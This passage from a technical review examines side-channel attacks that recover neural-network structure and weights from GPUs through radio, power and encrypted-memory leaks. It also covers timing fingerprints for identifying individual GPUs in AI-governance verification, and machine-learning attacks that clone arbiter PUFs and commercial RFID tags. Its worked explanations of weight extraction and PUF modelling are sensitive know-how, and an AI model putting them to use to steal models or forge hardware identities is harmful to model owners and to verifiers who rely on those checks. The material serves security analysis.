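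A recovered structure helps an attacker even when it contains mistakes. Park and colleagues trained a substitute network with the recovered structure of LeNet and used it to make images designed to fool a classifier. These images fooled the real LeNet 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with at most 34 per cent for images made with other well-known networks or random networks.

### Recovering structure from radio, power and heat

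A GPU also emits radio waves, mostly from parts that run continuously, such as its memory clock and voltage regulators. These waves grow stronger and weaker as the GPU reads and writes memory. Different layers of a model use memory differently, so the signal changes when one layer ends and the next begins.

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, also NDSS 2026) presents ModelSpy, an attack that uses this effect. The equipment, an antenna and a radio receiver, fits in a backpack. The attacker trains a neural network in advance to turn the signal into a list of layers. Labelled radio recordings are laborious to make, so Xiao and colleagues trained the network first on memory activity recorded inside their own GPUs, using 2,300 model structures, and then on radio signals from 260 more.

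In tests on another 260 structures and five models of consumer GPU, ModelSpy identified the correct type of layer 97.6 per cent of the time and got 94.0 per cent of the layers' settings right. The 97.6 per cent is a share of moments in the signal, so a slow layer counts for more than a fast one. A stricter measure counts the layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the recovered list of layers. This averaged 14 for every 100 layers in the real model, and was 20 for ResNet-101, a deep network with many branches.

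On one of the GPUs, ModelSpy still identified about 87 per cent of the signal correctly at five metres, but only 42 per cent at seven. A wall of wood, concrete or glass made little difference. Xiao and colleagues also recorded signals from Llama and a GPT-style model and could see the models' layers in them, but they left large models spread over several GPUs for future work.

When ModelSpy was trained on one GPU and tested on another of the same generation, it identified 91.6 per cent of the signal correctly for the older generation and 85.5 per cent for the newer. Across generations, the figure fell to 70.5 per cent. The hardware therefore affects the trace, but the GPUs were different products, so the drop does not show whether traces from two cards of the same model would differ.

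ModelSpy can't reach an AI model's weights, training data or source code, according to Popular Science, though that article and other press coverage describe the attack as a way to steal a model through a wall. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image networks that came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy, but they trained the copies on the same data as the originals, which a real attacker would have to get some other way.

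An attacker may not need an antenna, because NVIDIA's drivers report a GPU's power use and temperature to ordinary users. The readings cover the whole card even when several customers share it through MIG. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used these readings to identify transformers. When a transformer translates a sentence, each new word adds to the text it must process for the next one, so power use climbs in steps. The height and number of the steps depend on the model's size.

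They took about seven power readings a second for two minutes on an A40, a data-centre GPU. They identified a model's family more than 89 per cent of the time on average, and its number of layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer) every time. However, they made 100 recordings of each model and used 80 for training and 20 for testing, so every model in the test was also in the training data. This is easier than reconstructing unfamiliar structures, as ModelSpy had to do. The perfect score shows that the models on the list have different power patterns, but the test did not measure how well the method works on other models.

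Chaudhuri and colleagues also waited for the GPU to cool to 28°C before each recording, because a hot GPU draws more power. NVIDIA told them that operators should switch off these readings for sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG.

### Why weights are harder to recover

Park and colleagues compare eight attacks on neural networks, including their own, and six of them recover only structure. This is because a processor normally takes the same time to multiply 2 by 0.31 as by 0.87, reads either weight from the same address, and then goes on to the same next step. Two models with the same structure but different weights therefore run the same instructions in the same order. If the hardware behaved ideally, even a complete record of every delay and address would be the same for both.

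Cryptographers write software to perform the same operations whatever the key, because a program that does different things for a 0 and a 1 in the key reveals the key through its timing. Neural networks happen to work in much the same way, performing the same operations whatever their weights. According to *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), this is why engineers generally believed weights were safe inside a TEE. Even when a model stops early on easy inputs, the stopping point reveals little about individual weights because it depends on the model's prediction.

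Averaging more traces doesn't help, because they contain no signal about the weights' values. To recover the weights, an attacker has to find an effect that depends on those values.

### Three ways that weights do leak

Timing can reveal a model's *sparsity pattern*, meaning which of its weights are zero. THOR, an attack that exploits the fact that Intel's matrix unit multiplies by zero faster, took 50 minutes to find which of 64 weights were zero. At that rate, attacking a model with 7 billion weights would take about 10,000 years, even ignoring the difficulty of separating the effects of many layers.

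A second effect comes from how some TEEs encrypt memory. In AMD's SEV, the encrypted form of each memory block depends only on the data and the address. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted form stays the same, so a machine operator who can see the encrypted memory learns that the value didn't change. Neural networks repeatedly write to the same addresses as they add up products. If one product is zero, the running total doesn't change and neither does its encrypted form.

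These repeats depend on the weights but don't determine them all, because the program writes totals that mix weights with inputs. A few wrong weights can also ruin a model. Yuan and colleagues therefore gave up on recovering exact weights and trained a neural network to turn the record of repeats into weights for a substitute model that does the same job. The attacker needs to know only the model's input type and task type. One run of the victim is enough for a yes-or-no question, but for a choice among k categories the attacker must watch k runs and build k substitutes, each of which recognises one category.

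They produced more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, and the substitutes were right on 77 to 97 per cent of test examples. This is a serious leak, since the attacker never queries the victim model and doesn't need to know its structure. But the substitute is a different model with similar skill and possibly a different structure. Its weights would have a different hash, and it would sometimes give different answers. Park and colleagues add that an update to the processor's internal code can block HyperTheft's method of observation. On Intel's SGX, even the operator can't read the encrypted memory with software, so an attacker would have to tap the memory hardware.

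The most exact recovery uses electromagnetic measurements taken very close to the chip. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) attacked NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which manufacturers put in products such as cameras and drones. A chip's electromagnetic field depends slightly on how many of the bits it is handling are 1, or how many change from one value to the next. A GPU also computes a layer's output as a series of partial sums, each of which includes one or a few more weights.

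To find a weight, the attacker feeds in known inputs, guesses the weight and works out how strong the field should be for each input. A small example with whole numbers shows the idea. Suppose the weight is either 3 or 5 and the attacker knows the inputs:

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Bits equal to 1 | Product if the weight is 5 | Bits equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
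| 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 25 | 3 |

The weight is probably 3 if the field is strongest for an input of 5, and 5 if it is strongest for an input of 3. Real measurements are so noisy that the attacker needs millions of them. The attacker then picks the guess whose predictions correlate best with the recordings. Once they know one weight, they can calculate that partial sum and move on to the next weight.

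This worked on weights from real image networks, but the attacker has to open the device, hold a probe at the right spot over the chip and already know the model's structure. Horvath and colleagues spent ten days recording traces on the Jetson Nano, about 15 million of them according to Mohammadi and colleagues. Aligning the traces took another day or two, and each weight then took about six minutes to extract. The newer Orin Nano needed only a day of recording and a day of alignment.

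At six minutes each, 5 million weights would take one computer 57 years, but the work is easily split, and a thousand computers would finish in three weeks. Seven billion weights would take the same thousand computers about 80 years. The Jetson Nano also has only one streaming multiprocessor (SM), compared with 132 on an H200, and the GPU's many simultaneous threads are already the main source of noise in the attack. A large language model in a data centre is therefore a much harder target. The newer *Kraken* (Horvath, 2026) reports that a GPU's emissions can be detected through glass from a metre away, but describes the analysis of language-model weight leakage at that range as exploratory.

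### How much information an attacker would need

A model's structure takes far less information to describe than its weights. Yan and colleagues allowed 352 possible settings for a convolutional layer, or about 8.5 bits. Fifty such layers take about 425 bits, plus some more for the connections between them. A language model usually repeats the same block many times, so about a dozen numbers describe its structure. Both structures fit in less than 1,000 bits.

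Seven billion 16-bit weights come to about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits. The table below gives illustrative times for sending each item over two channels. One runs at 20 bits per second, the speed of the covert channel that Song and colleagues built between two GPUs. The other is hypothetical and carries a million bits per second without errors.

| Item | Size in bits | At 20 bits per second | At 1 million bits per second |
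|---|---|---|---|
| A private key | 256 | 13 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| A model's layout | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 1 millisecond |
| 7 billion 16-bit weights | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 177 years | 31 hours |

A program that already has the weights and is deliberately sending them would need only 31 hours, or about eight if the weights were rounded to 4 bits. An outsider who records ordinary inference for 31 hours gets hardly any information about the weights. Size protects only large secrets. A private key is smaller than a layout, so its safety depends entirely on whether the chip leaks it.

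Anyone can read the structure of an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, in the files that come with it, so an attacker doesn't need a trace to learn it. A trace can still show which model is running, and this takes little information, since 20 bits are enough to pick one model out of a million. If the model is a published one running unchanged, the attacker can then download the weights. If its owner has trained it further on private data, the layout normally stays the same, so the trace identifies the published original but doesn't reveal the changes.

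### Copying the model and copying the chip

The attacks on structure and weights rely on patterns that are shared by all chips of the same type. In BarraCUDA, for example, the attacker first studies how weights leak on their own board, then applies what they learned to the victim's board. This works only if the two boards leak in much the same way, and that similarity would make them hard to tell apart.

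There are two partial exceptions, both involving secrets that a designer has tied to the weights. DeepAttest checks for a secret mark in a model's weights, and an exact copy of the weights would include the mark. Another scheme ties some of a model's scaling parameters to a physically unclonable function (PUF). Someone who recovered the values the chip uses while running could probably run the model without the PUF. In both cases the attacker gets around a restriction on the model, but still can't make another chip produce the original's responses.

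In the hospital example, the provider already has the medical model's full structure and weights, and can run it on a cheaper machine. That machine can't sign the hospital's random number because it doesn't have the enrolled chip's key. If the hospital uses a timing probe instead, it measures the cheaper machine's delays. Whether these differ enough from the enrolled chip's delays to expose the switch depends on how much chips of the same type vary.

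## Can execution timing identify one particular chip?

In two small studies of data-centre GPUs, one with two cards and the other with 24, timing could tell apart chips of the same model. Nobody yet knows whether it would work among the many thousands of cards of a popular model, or after a card has run for years. Many other "GPU fingerprints" identify only the model of GPU, so they would not detect whether the hospital's provider had swapped the enrolled card for another of the same model.

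### Fingerprints of a GPU model

Some of these fingerprints come from rounding rather than timing. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer starts from the left, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. NVIDIA's libraries choose different routines for different GPUs, and those routines can add numbers in different orders.

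In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) use these differences in a scheme for monitoring what a GPU is doing. The verifier first fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. The GPU runs a fixed set of network layers on a fixed input, and a hash of the rounding errors becomes an identifier. The GPU then uses this identifier to scramble the data before answering the verifier's challenge, so a GPU with a different identifier would answer wrongly. The identifier shows which model of GPU responded, but not which card. Monfared and colleagues accept this because they only want to stop people passing the work to a different kind of hardware. They have not measured how often the scheme would raise false alarms or miss cheating.

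They took the idea from *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), by Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, who wanted to make models run only on approved GPUs. Clifford's team tried both rounding and timing as sources of a key that would unlock the model. For the timing version, which they call a clock fingerprint, a program repeatedly adds numbers and counts the clock cycles this takes, keeping the fastest of several tries. The results depended on the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs:

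| GPU | Cycles with CUDA 11.7 | Cycles with CUDA 12.1 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 280,154 | 309,338 |
| A40 | 280,154 | 309,338 |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 280,154 | 309,338 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 283,742 | 313,438 |
| H100 NVL | 259,708 | 292,988 |

The top three rows are different products with identical counts. Clifford and colleagues tested 17 GPU models with CUDA 11.7 and found only five different counts. Changing the software moved the A6000's count by 29,184 cycles, more than the gap between any two of those 17 models. The two columns also differ in the version of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, but the same jump appeared between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 in another pair of A6000 tests that kept PyTorch the same. Clifford and colleagues also report two different counts for the RTX 4090 with the same software versions, and they don't explain why.

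Rounding errors distinguished the models better, giving 13 identifiers for the same 17 models. The A40, A6000 and 3090 Ti still shared an identifier, so Monfared and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that rounding errors uniquely characterise a GPU model.

Alpay and Alpay identify a GPU's model from its memory layout. They time reads from every SM to 64 places spread across the GPU's main memory, then group the SMs that have similar delays. On a V100 they found no clear groups. On an H200 they found two groups of 66 SMs, with a delay of 31 cycles for reaching the other group's memory. On a B200, which has two pieces of silicon, they found two groups of 74. They tested only one card of each model, but this matters less for a fingerprint that comes from the design all cards of a model share.

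### Mapping the delays inside an L40

Identifying a single card requires a measurement that varies between cards of the same model. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, looked for one in the L2 cache of the L40, a data-centre GPU with 142 SMs. NVIDIA's software presents this cache as a single 96-mebibyte block, but it is physically divided into slices, which each SM reaches through a network on the chip. Some routes through that network take longer than others.

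Their probe is much like the one that Alpay and Alpay use, and works in five steps:

1. The program starts 142 copies of itself, and each copy asks for more than half of an SM's local memory. Two copies therefore can't fit on one SM, so every SM gets exactly one.
2. Each copy reads the number of the SM it is running on.
3. The copies take turns, so that they don't slow each other down.
4. On its turn, a copy brings a line of data into the L2 cache and then reads it 8,192 times. Each read needs the result of the one before, so the reads can't overlap. The copy uses an instruction that skips the SM's own L1 cache.
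5. The copy divides the total number of clock cycles by 8,192 to get the average delay of one read.

Alpay and Başaran repeated this for 256 neighbouring lines of memory, which are spread over different slices. The result is a table with 142 rows, one for each SM, and 256 columns.

The delays in this table range from 222 to 339 cycles, or about 89 to 136 nanoseconds. Averaging each row gives one figure per SM, ranging from 250 to 307 cycles. A typical entry changed by only about 0.006 cycles when the measurement was repeated. A GPU's clock counts whole cycles, so this precision comes from averaging 8,192 reads. A change of 0.006 cycles per read adds up to about 50 cycles over the whole series.

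A simple formula describes most of the table:

delay = overall average + adjustment for the SM + adjustment for the slice

The delay when an SM reads from a slice is roughly the overall average plus the SM's usual offset and the slice's usual offset. If the average is 278 cycles, an SM that is usually 20 cycles slow, reading from a slice that is usually 10 cycles fast, should take about 288. This formula accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in the L40's table, and adding a term for how particular SMs and slices interact raises that to 98 per cent. SMs whose numbers are 72 apart, such as 49 and 121, have delays that differ by only 0.99 cycles on average.

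Alpay and Başaran attribute the symmetry to the chip's layout, in which two similar clusters of SMs sit on one piece of silicon. Every L40 has that layout, so a wide range of delays within one card is not evidence that two cards differ. The researchers had to measure a second card to find out whether they do.

### Comparing two L40s

The second L40 had almost the same average delay as the first, 277.8 cycles compared with 277.5, but the individual SMs differed much more. After removing the difference in averages, the gaps between same-numbered SMs on the two cards had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, about 2,000 times the noise of 0.006 cycles. The largest gap was 37.7 cycles. A classifier trained on measurements from both cards told them apart 100 per cent of the time, even when it could not use the difference in averages.

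The correlation between the two cards' maps was 0.63, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the delays rise and fall together perfectly. Squaring 0.63 gives about 0.4, so one card's map predicts roughly 40 per cent of the variation in the other's. The shared variation presumably comes from the cards' common design.

In another test that supports the finding, Alpay and Başaran trained a program on the first card to work out which SM it was running on from 32 delays. It was right 99.2 per cent of the time on that card but never on the second. A version trained on the second card was right 98.6 per cent of the time on that card.

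The cause of the differences between cards is less clear. The L40's chip design has 144 SMs, but each card uses only 142, and the two unused ones can be in different places on different cards. Alpay and Başaran think the most likely cause is a combination of these unused SMs and random manufacturing variation. Their experiment can't separate the two, but there is reason to suspect that the unused SMs matter more. Digital circuits pass data along in step with a clock, so a slightly slow transistor usually doesn't change how many clock cycles the data takes to arrive. An unused SM could also shift the numbering of those after it, in which case the comparison would pair SMs in different places on the two cards.

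The number of ways to leave out two SMs is limited, but random variation in manufacturing could give every card its own pattern.

The two cards were also in different machines with different drivers, so some of the difference could come from the software. Clifford and colleagues' results show that software can change timing a great deal. However, slowing every SM equally would change the average without changing the pattern, so it wouldn't explain why these cards have matching averages but different patterns. Running one card with both drivers would settle the question, but Alpay and Başaran didn't report doing this.

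### Does the fingerprint last?

The hospital would enrol a chip on one day and check it weeks later, perhaps while the chip is busy. To test the effect of heavy use, Alpay and Başaran ran the first L40 at full load for an hour, reaching 63°C, and measured it every minute. The average delay of each SM hardly changed. The map taken under load had a correlation of 1.000 with the one taken at idle.

The finer details did change under load. The accuracy of the program that recognised SMs from 32 delays fell from 99.2 per cent to 8.5 per cent when they trained it on the idle card and tested it under load. Training it on measurements taken under load brought accuracy back to 91.4 per cent. They attributed the drop to the change in operating conditions. Another possibility is that the load program, which filled 38 gibibytes of memory, pushed the probe's data to different physical addresses and so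 to different slices. Either way, a verifier who relies on the fine detail would have to enrol the card under the conditions in which it will later be checked, or use only the averages and lose some of the information that distinguishes cards.

Alpay and Alpay ran a longer test for their topology certificate, a short signed-off summary of a GPU's delays that a verifier can check by recomputing hashes, without a GPU. They kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, at full load for six hours at about 62°C and took 358 maps. Every map correlated above 0.999 with the first. A typical SM's delay varied by 0.09 cycles over the six hours, about 15 times the noise that Alpay and Başaran found between quick repetitions on the L40. This is a more realistic noise floor for a verifier, who will always compare measurements taken some time apart, and it is still far smaller than a 12-cycle difference between cards.

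The certificate paper also reports 100 per cent accuracy in telling two chips apart, but this is a much weaker result than the one for the L40s. The chips were an RTX 5090 with 170 SMs and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so counting the SMs would have been enough to distinguish them. Alpay and Alpay did remove differences in average delay before the comparison, which makes it a fairer test of the pattern. But the patterns of two products can differ because their designs differ. They concede that testing two different products can't show whether the method separates cards of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that claim. One of the papers they cite, Spy in the GPU-box, is about spying on another GPU's workload.

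Six hours at a steady temperature is a short test for a device that may spend years in a data centre. Neither study measured a card before and after a restart, a driver update or a move to another machine, or across a controlled range of temperatures. Heat and voltage also gradually slow a card's transistors as it ages. If the L40's pattern comes mainly from which SMs are unused, ageing should affect it little, because the unused SMs stay the same. A fingerprint that depends on tiny differences in speed would be more likely to change.

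### A race between the SMs of an H200

Tee and Happel tested more cards of the same model than either of these studies did. In their test, threads race to a shared counter over many rounds. In each round, the verifier's seed selects one thread on every SM and gives it a short delay. Each thread records the number it finds on the counter, so a low number means an early arrival. The fingerprint is the full list of these numbers from all the rounds. Tee and Happel developed the program largely by trial and error, because NVIDIA doesn't publish enough about the chip to predict the outcome.

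The distance between two fingerprints is the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries. If one list began 3, 7, 5 and another 4, 7, 2, the first three entries would add 1 + 0 + 3, or 4, to the distance. A card's fingerprints should be closer to each other than to those of any other card.

They rented 24 H200s and ran the race ten times on each card with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For every card and seed, eight runs were the enrolment records and the other two were later checks. Matching each check to its nearest record identified the right card 98.8 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5 per cent. Some runs were unusually noisy, so they also tried making two checks and keeping the one that matched a record more closely. This identified the right card every time, with an interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

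These are good results for a method that uses no machine learning. The interval is about what 240 successes in 240 attempts would give, but all those attempts used the same 24 cards. It therefore measures how reliably the method recognises these cards, and gives very little evidence about whether a 25th card might resemble one of them.

The test was also easier than the check the hospital needs, because the program only had to choose the nearest of 24 enrolled cards, and the right answer was always among them. Given a card that nobody had enrolled, the program would still name whichever enrolled card was nearest. To reject unenrolled cards, the verifier has to set a maximum distance. A stricter limit lets fewer of them through but rejects the genuine card more often when runs are noisy. Tee and Happel show that distances between runs on the same card are mostly smaller than distances between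 runs on different cards, but they don't report how often each kind of error would occur at a given limit.

If the genuine card failed 1.2 per cent of single-run checks, a daily check would raise about four false alarms a year, which is a good reason to make two runs each time. Tee and Happel say they still need to test more cards and more seeds, and to find out whether the fingerprint survives transport, power cycling, temperature changes and ageing.

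### Fingerprints taken through a web browser

Researchers who study online tracking have tested far more devices, though with rougher measurements. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) fingerprinted GPUs from an ordinary web page. The page has the GPU draw a set of points at once, one of which requires a slow calculation. The drawing isn't finished until the slow point is, so the total time depends on the speed of the compute unit that handled that point. The page then repeats the drawing, making a different point slow each time, and records how long each drawing takes.

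In the laboratory, GPU timings helped to distinguish devices with identical hardware and software, including sets from Intel, Apple, NVIDIA and Samsung. Outside the laboratory, Laor and colleagues collected almost 371,000 fingerprints over several months from more than 2,500 devices belonging to volunteers. Adding GPU timings to an existing tracking method increased the median time it could track a device by up to 67 per cent.

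This figure measures how much the timings add to other clues, such as the browser version and screen size, not the error rate of timing alone. The devices also had 1,605 different GPU configurations, an average of fewer than two devices per configuration, so the method had few chances to confuse identical cards in the field study. The study is still useful evidence that GPU timings carry some lasting information over months of normal use, which none of the data-centre studies has tested.

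*CPU-Auth* (Swift, written in 2024 and posted in October 2026) applies a similar idea to CPUs. A web page alternates between giving the processor heavy work and letting it rest, which makes its speed and voltage change. Throughout, the page repeatedly times a fixed calculation, and the changing times reflect how that processor speeds up and slows down. A neural network then compares two recordings of these times to predict whether they came from the same device.

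Swift collected over 50,000 recordings, but the test needs at least two from the same device, and only 225 devices supplied that many. The best network was right 95 per cent of the time. It recognised every pair from the same device, but one in ten of the pairs it accepted came from different devices. A simpler method that measured the distance between recordings was right 69 per cent of the time.

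The 95 per cent accuracy may come from only 40 pairs. Swift set aside 9,448 pairs for testing, half from the same device and half from different devices. With that even split, the reported error rates would give an accuracy of 94.4 per cent, not 95. The error rates and the accuracy match exactly if the test had 40 pairs and the network got 38 right. The scores for Swift's other two networks also fit 40 pairs exactly. The networks processed pairs in batches of 64, which would leave 40 of the 9,448 pairs for the last batch. Swift may therefore have reported the scores for that batch alone.

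Swift leaves same-model devices, temperature and changes over time to future work. Telling a phone from a laptop is enough for many of the pairs, so CPU-Auth is not yet evidence that timing can identify one CPU among others of its type.

### Why 100 per cent on two cards says little about a million

Two cards make only one pair, so a perfect score at telling them apart is compatible with almost any rate of look-alikes among L40s. If nine out of ten pairs looked alike, a researcher who tested one pair would still find a difference one time in ten.

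Twenty-four cards make 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2), which is much better. If none of those pairs look alike, the true rate is probably below about 1 per cent. This treats the pairs as independent, which is generous because each card appears in 23 of them. But even a rate of 1 per cent would be far too high for a large population, as the table shows for a million cards:

| Chance that two random cards look alike | Expected look-alikes for one card | Expected look-alike pairs in total |
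|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 500,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 | 0.5 |

The highest acceptable rate depends on what the verifier wants to know. The hospital compares one card with one record, so it needs the value in the middle column to be small. An export authority that finds an unlabelled card and wants to identify it among a million also needs that value to be small. A registry that promises every card a unique fingerprint needs the value in the last column to be below one, which requires a rate of about one in a trillion.

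A dishonest provider can also search for a match deliberately. If 1 in 100 cards of the right model passes as the enrolled card, a provider with 300 spares would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The provider needs only access to a large stock of cards and a copy of the enrolled fingerprint to compare them with, and does not have to forge anything.

The L40 study did find a large difference between its two cards, about 2,000 times the noise, and it had 142 delays to compare. If each delay varied independently by several cycles from card to card, two cards would almost never match by chance, even among a million. But one pair of cards can't show that the delays vary independently, and the case for unique fingerprints depends on that.

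An L40 has two unused SMs out of 144, and there are 10,296 ways to choose them. If that choice accounted for the whole difference between cards, each pattern would be shared by an average of about 97 cards in a million. If the factory can only switch off SMs in fixed pairs, there would be 72 patterns, each shared by about 14,000 cards. The two cards that Alpay and Başaran tested would have looked just as different in either case. Testing whether the unused SMs explain the whole difference would require measuring a few hundred L40s and checking whether cards with the same unused SMs can still be told apart.

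## When does part of a physical fingerprint determine the rest?

Whether the delays on an L40 vary independently affects how easily someone could copy its fingerprint, as well as whether the fingerprint is unique. If a few hidden quantities determine all of a device's answers, a small leak can reveal those quantities and let an attacker work out every other answer. Leaked answers don't help predict the rest if each answer has a separate cause. The risk of copying therefore depends on how many independent unknowns the device has and how many of them the leak reveals, and even a fingerprint with a huge number of answers may have very few unknowns.

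Researchers have studied this question longest for physically unclonable functions (PUFs), circuits whose answers depend on random manufacturing variation. Two common designs are near opposite extremes in how much some answers reveal about the rest. In a typical arbiter PUF, 65 numbers determine about 18 billion billion answers. In an SRAM PUF, the memory cells' answers are nearly random and independent of one another.

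### How an arbiter PUF turns delays into answers

An arbiter PUF starts two signals at the same moment on parallel paths through a chain of stages, usually 64 or 128. Each bit of the challenge controls one stage. If the bit is 0, the signals go straight on, and if it is 1, they swap paths. The routes have identical designs, but tiny differences between transistors make some slightly faster. At the end, a small circuit called the arbiter outputs 1 if the signal on the top path arrives first and 0 otherwise.

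A 64-stage chain accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, far too many to record, but its answers are easy to predict because the stage delays add together.

Let Δ be how far the top signal is behind the bottom one. A stage set to "straight" adds its own small difference, p, to Δ. A stage set to "swap" exchanges the signals, which reverses the sign of Δ, and then adds another small difference, q. If s is +1 when the challenge bit is 0 and −1 when it is 1, one formula covers both cases:

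new Δ = s × old Δ + (p + q)/2 + s × (p − q)/2

Applying this formula at every stage and collecting the terms gives the standard model, which Gao, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *MLMSA*, also use:

Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₆₄Φ₆₄ + w₆₅

Each Φ is the product of the s values from that stage to the last one, so it is always +1 or −1 and anyone who knows the challenge can calculate it. The weights, w₁ to w₆₅, combine the p and q values of neighbouring stages and are specific to the chip. In shorter notation, Δ = w·Φ(c), where c is the challenge. The response is 1 if Δ is negative and 0 otherwise. The chain has 128 p and q values, but they affect the response only through these 65 combinations.

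### A three-stage example

A chain with three stages has eight challenges and four weights. Suppose the weights are 4, 3, 2 and −2 picoseconds, so that Δ = 4Φ₁ + 3Φ₂ + 2Φ₃ − 2. The attacker doesn't know these numbers and sees only the first four responses in this table:

| Challenge | Φ₁, Φ₂, Φ₃ | Δ (hidden) | Response | Seen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | +1, +1, −1 | 3 | 0 | yes |
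| 110 | +1, −1, +1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 101 | +1, −1, −1 | −3 | 1 | yes |
| 100 | −1, +1, +1 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| 000 | +1, +1, +1 | 7 | 0 | no |
| 111 | −1, +1, −1 | −5 | 1 | no |
| 010 | −1, −1, +1 | −7 | 1 | no |
| 001 | −1, −1, −1 | −11 | 1 | no |

Challenges 011 and 101 differ only in Φ₂. The responses show that Δ is positive for the first and negative for the second, so w₂ must be positive. Comparing 110 with 101 in the same way shows that w₃ is positive.

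The response to 100 shows that Δ is negative for that challenge. Challenges 111, 010 and 001 have the same Φ₁ as 100 but a lower Φ₂, a lower Φ₃ or both. That can only make Δ more negative, so all three responses must be 1. Going from 011 to 000 raises Φ₃, which makes the already positive Δ larger, so the response to 000 must be 0. The attacker now knows all eight responses without working out any of the weights.

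A less lucky choice of four pairs might have left some responses undecided. But the advantage grows quickly with the length of the chain. A complete list of responses for 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ entries, yet a rule of this form can produce at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ different lists, so the whole list contains at most 4,096 bits of information.

### Modelling attacks

Sixty-four stages are too many to work through by hand, so attackers use a program to find the weights. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues (2013), in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, got their best results with logistic regression. The program starts with arbitrary weights, calculates how probable they make the recorded responses, and adjusts them step by step to raise that probability.

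A few hundred pairs are enough for a useful model of a 64-stage chain. The number needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of stages, and more pairs give a more accurate model. In simulation, Rührmair and colleagues reached their targets of predicting 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent of new responses correctly.

The 95 per cent target matters in practice because a real arbiter PUF's responses vary. A temperature change of 45°C alters nearly 5 per cent of them. A verifier has to tolerate that many errors to accept the genuine device, so it would also accept an emulator that is right 95 per cent of the time.

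Rührmair and colleagues also attacked real circuits. They collected 200,000 pairs from each of 20 arbiter PUFs, ten on configurable chips and ten on custom-made ones. The attacks worked almost as well as in simulation. This supports the many later studies that tested attacks only on simulated PUFs, at least for delay-based designs and attacks that use only responses.

Optical PUFs share this weakness with electronic ones. In an optical PUF, laser light passes through a material full of randomly placed particles and makes a pattern of speckles. Lachner (2021), in *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions*, trained models to predict these patterns. The best model predicted a simulated device almost perfectly, and on data from a real device, every model met Lachner's standard for a successful attack. Earlier attacks on optical PUFs had also worked because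 the physics is largely linear.

### Hiding the chains behind an XOR

Designers responded by combining several chains. An XOR arbiter PUF sends the same challenge to every chain and outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. The attacker sees only this combined output, which flips if any one chain's output changes.

This adds few unknowns, since ten chains of 64 stages have 650 weights. Rührmair and colleagues found that the number of pairs needed also rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The search is difficult because the program often settles on wrong weights and has to start again, and the expected number of restarts climbs steeply with each extra chain. The recorded responses may therefore determine all the weights even though the attacker can't calculate them.

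This seemed to be good protection for a while. According to Gao and colleagues, the best neural networks trained only on responses could model seven chains of 128 stages, but needed 30 million pairs. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a newer search method, CalyPSO, that has modeled 20 chains from responses alone, using a powerful server.

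Adding chains also makes the PUF less consistent. If each chain repeats its own answer 97 per cent of the time, four chains repeat their combined answer 89 per cent of the time, and sixteen only 69 per cent. This inconsistency makes verification harder, and it also turned out to be the most useful information for an attacker.

### Why inconsistent answers give the chains away

The response shows which signal won the race but not by how much. Repeating the same query gives a hint about the margin, because random noise almost never changes the result when one signal wins easily, but the result varies when the race is nearly a tie.

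Suppose an attacker sends one challenge ten times and gets ten 1s, then sends a second challenge ten times and gets six 1s and four 0s. At least one chain must have been close to a tie on the second challenge. The attacker doesn't know which one, but can guess the weights of a single chain, calculate which challenges would bring it close to a tie, and check whether the real PUF tends to be inconsistent on those challenges. Near-ties in the other chains make this comparison noisier but don't prevent it.

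Sayadi and colleagues credit this attack to Becker, who published it in 2015. It lets the attacker find the 65 weights of each chain one chain at a time, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of chains. The XOR hides each chain's answer but not how close the chains are to changing their answers.

Becker also cloned commercial PUF-based RFID tags, which are marketed for access control and detecting counterfeit goods. Each tag put four scrambled versions of a challenge through a single arbiter chain and combined the four answers with an XOR. An ordinary modelling attack was enough, using 1,024 response bits, which took less than a fifth of a second to collect, and about 40 seconds of computing on a laptop. The model predicted about 86 per cent of responses, close to the tags' own consistency of 87.5 per cent. Becker loaded the model onto a programmable card costing less than $25,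 and the test software supplied with the tags accepted the card as genuine.

### Adding power measurements

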